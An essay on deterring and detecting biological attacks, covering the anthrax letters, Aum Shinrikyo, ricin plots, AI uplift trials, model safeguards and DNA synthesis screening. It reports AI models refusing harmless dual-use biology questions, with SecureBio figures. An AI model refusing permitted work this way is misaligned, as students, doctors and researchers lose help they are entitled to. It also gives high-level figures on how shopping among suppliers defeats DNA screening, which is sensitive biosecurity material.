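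When each biological attack is unlikely to succeed, deterring 99 of 100 would-be attackers prevents nearly as large a share of the expected harm as it does for fraud. Most of the harm would remain only if the one undeterred attacker would probably succeed, and there is no sign that anyone has come close to having such a high chance of success.

More realistically, offenders differ. Suppose 99 of the 100 each want to poison one person and would succeed, while the last wants to start the epidemic and has a 1% chance of doing so. The expected deaths are 99 from the poisoners and 10,000 from the last person, so deterring every poisoner saves 99 lives but leaves 99% of the expected deaths. The threat of punishment probably does work roughly this way, deterring poisoners more than people who want a pandemic. Someone who poisons a relative for an inheritance wants to be free to spend it, whereas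 someone who wants a pandemic may expect to die in it. In Becker's formula, the harm of punishment to that person is close to zero, so a higher probability of conviction adds almost no deterrence.

Because serious attacks are rare, it is also hard to know whether any policy works. If the chance of one were 10% a year, a decade without an attack would still happen about a third of the time, so such a decade is poor evidence of safety.

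### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax to news organisations and senators in the United States. Doctors identified 22 cases between 4 October and 20 November, and five of the patients died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

The inquiry that followed was the largest into a biological attack in American history. The Justice Department counts more than 10,000 witness interviews, 80 searches and 5,750 grand jury subpoenas across six continents, and 29 laboratories helped with the science. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, puts the task force at 25 to 30 full-time investigators. The case stayed open for more than eight years, which implies between 210 and 250 person-years of work, excluding the laboratories.

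Investigators long suspected the wrong man, a former army scientist named Steven Hatfill. The attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest" in 2002, but prosecutors never charged him, and in 2008 the government cleared him and paid him a settlement of millions of dollars. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory who had earlier helped the FBI examine the evidence. He killed himself in July 2008, shortly before prosecutors could charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

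The anthrax attack killed five people and led to an enormous investigation but no trial. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he kept working with dangerous microbes for about six years afterward, and only his own choices kept him from attacking again. The disease did not keep spreading during the slow investigation because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. A contagious disease would have done its harm long before investigators identified anyone.

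### Tracing a microbe to its source

The case against Ivins relied partly on microbial forensics, which tries to trace a microbe to its source. Microbes pick up small mutations as people grow them, so two samples that share several rare mutations probably have a common ancestor. The FBI collected about 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and looked for four mutations its scientists had found in the microbes from the letters. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a flask that Ivins looked after.

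In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review this work. The council's committee agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the strain, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee's chair called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not say that the FBI had accused the wrong man, and the Justice Department also had other kinds of evidence, such as Ivins's late hours alone in the laboratory.

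A defence lawyer could still have challenged the genetic evidence on several grounds. When human DNA matches a suspect, an expert can tell the jury how rare that profile is in the population. Nobody has a comparable survey of the world's microbes, and the FBI's collection relied on laboratories, including the one where the suspect worked, to send in honest samples. Even a perfect match would only have led to a flask that other people also had access to, so investigators still had to work out who had used it.

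Genetic engineering attribution is a newer technique that tries to identify who altered a microbe. Scientists have habits in how they design DNA, and software can learn to associate those habits with particular laboratories. In a public contest in 2020, teams tried to match DNA designs to more than 1,300 laboratories. The best entry's first guess was correct about 80% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its first ten guesses about 95% of the time.

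A list of ten laboratories would save detectives months, but it is much weaker as proof. The contest mostly concerned laboratories that had shared their designs, which a secret weapons project would not do. If the culprit's laboratory has only a 50% chance of being in the database, the first guess is right about 40% of the time. Laboratories also copy each other's designs, and an attacker could do so deliberately to incriminate someone else. If the attacker uses a natural microbe, there is no engineering to analyse.

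Attribution may deter governments better than individuals. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by a Harvard team (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), devotes a chapter to attribution and treats it as a form of deterrence. If a government used a disease as a weapon, others could retaliate against its country, army or economy without first proving the case to a jury. Being identified would not deter an individual who planned to die.

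### What the Japanese police knew

Unlike the investigators of the anthrax letters, who began with no suspect, the Japanese police already suspected the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo before its worst attack, in which members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the cult had also tried to make biological ones. The case is probably the best evidence of what police can do about a group that wants to kill many people.

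There had been warnings for years. Members of the cult had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, but the police had not solved the case. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The attack killed eight people and injured 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by PSIA, Japan's domestic intelligence agency. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Later that year they found traces of sarin in soil near an Aum compound, and a national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995.

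Takashi Kakimi, who took over the police agency's criminal affairs bureau in September 1993, has said that officers did not then see the cult as dangerous. "We were completely behind," he told The Japan Times (2025). They eventually planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. The cult attacked two days before it, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000, as *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book, recounts. (Some official counts give 12 or 13 deaths.)

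The cult seems to have known the raid was coming. WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack* reports that the national police chief at the time later said he had received a tip that Aum might do something because it expected a search on that date. Enforcement may therefore have hastened the attack. Once the leaders expected the police within days, holding back would no longer keep them out of prison, but attacking the capital might delay the raid. The threat of execution did not stop them either, and Japan hanged 13 members in 2018.

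The police did not face most of the obstacles that protect a fraudster abroad. The suspects lived in Japan, at addresses the police knew, and the police had evidence against them. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, Kakimi says the police could have searched the cult's premises before completing their investigations, because they already suspected that it had sarin. They were wary of acting against a religious organisation, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until a month after the attack. But they could have searched over the kidnappings that victims' families had reported, so a bolder police force could probably have prevented the attack with existing laws.

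### Plots that police stopped in time

Police have acted sooner in several more recent cases, most of them involving the poison ricin. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess a biological or toxin weapon, so police do not have to wait until someone is hurt. In the United States, a person can get up to ten years in prison for possessing a toxin in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, even if prosecutors can't prove how they meant to use it.

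| Place and year | Alleged or proven conduct | What gave the suspect away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, 2015 | Trying to buy ricin online | The seller was an undercover FBI agent | Eight years in prison |
| Cologne, 2018 | Making ricin for a terrorist attack | A tip from a foreign intelligence service about purchases | Ten years in prison |
| US border with Canada, 2020 | Posting ricin to President Trump | Staff who screen the White House's mail | Almost 22 years in prison |
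| Gujarat, 2025 | Preparing ricin for a terrorist attack | Indian counter-terrorism police had the suspect under investigation | Arrest of a doctor and two other men |

These cases are successes for policing, and they show that enforcement can come before the harm. However, nobody knows how many similar plots the police missed. In Southport, England, officers found ricin in a teenager's bedroom in 2024 only after he had stabbed three girls to death. He had been referred to the government's counter-extremism programme three times before the attack.

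The suspects in the table all gave themselves away by dealing with someone else, such as a seller or the postal service. A scientist who already works with dangerous microbes has less need to deal with others, and the FBI took years to suspect Ivins. Ricin is also a poison, so it can't spread from one victim to another. Arrests of would-be poisoners are therefore weak evidence about whether the police would catch someone working on a contagious disease, who could do far more damage by succeeding once.

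### How much AI adds

Biological attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult, and AI might make them easier. The best direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

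Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

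This supports the sceptics, who argue that the main barrier is hands-on skill. A model can explain a technique, but a novice still has to carry it out and notice when it has gone wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), who ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also say that a lack of hands-on skill is what usually holds untrained people back. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to practise, yet the Council on Foreign Relations reports that it failed in at least nine attempts at a biological attack.

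But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so even someone who completed them all might not have been able to manage a real project alone.

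A 1.4-fold increase would be modest for most crimes. But if an attack that kills a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and AI makes it 1.4 times as likely, that adds 400 expected deaths a year. The trial can't show that AI raises the risk of a whole attack by this much, but the arithmetic explains why biosecurity researchers worry about effects that would hardly matter for fraud.

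Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that many participants did not know how to use them to full effect. The study was smaller than the trial, with 57 participants, but their results do not conflict. Together they suggest that in mid-2025 AI had greatly reduced novices' lack of knowledge but done little about their lack of practical skill.

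If so, people who already have some skill may gain the most. A trained biologist who lacks expertise in one area can ask better questions than a novice and is more likely to spot a wrong answer. Nobody seems to have run a trial like Hong's with such people, although they are probably the ones to worry about first.

Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company treats the model as having crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with making known weapons. The company does not think the model has crossed the higher threshold, for new weapons, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Treating a model as over a threshold can be a precaution. When Anthropic first tightened its biological safeguards in 2025, it had not shown that its best model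 would help people who had basic scientific training, but it could no longer confidently rule this out.

The judgement about the higher threshold is partly subjective. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the evidence on the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and considered its strategic judgement and ideas weak. Such tests are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. The sceptics were largely right about novices using the models of mid-2025, but their evidence is more than a year old, and nobody has published a comparable trial of today's models.

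### Safeguards and laboratory licences

Model safeguards are better suited to preventing biological misuse than fraud, because fewer honest people need the most dangerous answers. But dangerous requests are still hard to separate from legitimate ones. Constantin reports that after Anthropic relaxed its biology rules in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still refused dual-use questions in virology and toxicology. Most people who ask about those subjects are students, doctors or researchers.

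Outsiders have begun to measure both kinds of mistake. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, has written 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless ones to ones it thinks no public model should answer. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results for models from ten developers over a month in the autumn. Most models changed little. One Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, but still refused more than two in five. SecureBio had earlier found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so a single test before release may not show how a safeguard behaves a month later.

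Providers can also ban users they suspect of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. As with hackers, a ban stops a user only until they find another model.

Laboratory licensing limits who can handle dangerous microbes. American laboratories that keep the most dangerous ones must register with the government, and the FBI checks their staff. Britain requires laboratories to tell the Home Office what they hold. In July 2026 the White House added a policy on high-risk research. National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya says it treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds scientists, institutions and funders accountable for how they assess the risks (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk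 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

Licensing would not have stopped Ivins, who was allowed to work with anthrax, but it keeps the number of possible insiders small, which also helps investigators after an attack. It does not cover microbes that arrive from abroad. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, points out that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

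### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone without access to a dangerous microbe might try to build one from synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. A careful supplier compares each order with a list of worrying sequences and checks whether the customer has a good reason for ordering them. The idea goes back to 2002, when scientists showed they could make a virus from its published sequence. Companies began screening voluntarily a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Like a bank's delay on a payment, screening does not depend on detecting that someone used AI.

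The United States made its rules much stricter for some buyers on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements. Suppliers must screen orders with software that a government laboratory has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in laboratories, which must refuse any job that the screening software has not approved. It takes full effect in October 2027.

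The penalties are well designed. An institution can lose its funding immediately and go without it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Like a large AI company, a university is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also change the policy. Two bills in Congress would go further, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an *Open Letter* in GEN (2026).

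Europe has no binding rule on screening yet. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. British guidance from 2024 recommends that suppliers screen but does not require it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but a small company that sells only at home has no such incentive.

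Screening also misses some dangerous orders. Software that looks for known sequences may not recognise one that AI has redesigned, so NTI wants the government to test for this. Attackers can also look for a supplier with weak screening or none. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise worrying sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random has a 72% chance of stopping it. Someone who tries five suppliers then has an 81% chance that at least one will fill the order.

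Screening can still help, because a stopped order can lead to an investigation. An attacker who tries one supplier after another has a 72% chance of setting off an alarm on the first order. If the supplier reports it and the police follow up, he may not get five attempts. This depends on his not knowing which suppliers are careless, so Monrad and colleagues also want published information to leave some doubt about that.

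Under the new American policy, the screening software will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Most will come from researchers with a good explanation, so someone has to sort through them, and the government has not promised to fund all of this work. But a suspicious order comes with a customer's name and address before anyone has fallen ill, whereas the FBI spent years trying to identify who sent the anthrax letters.
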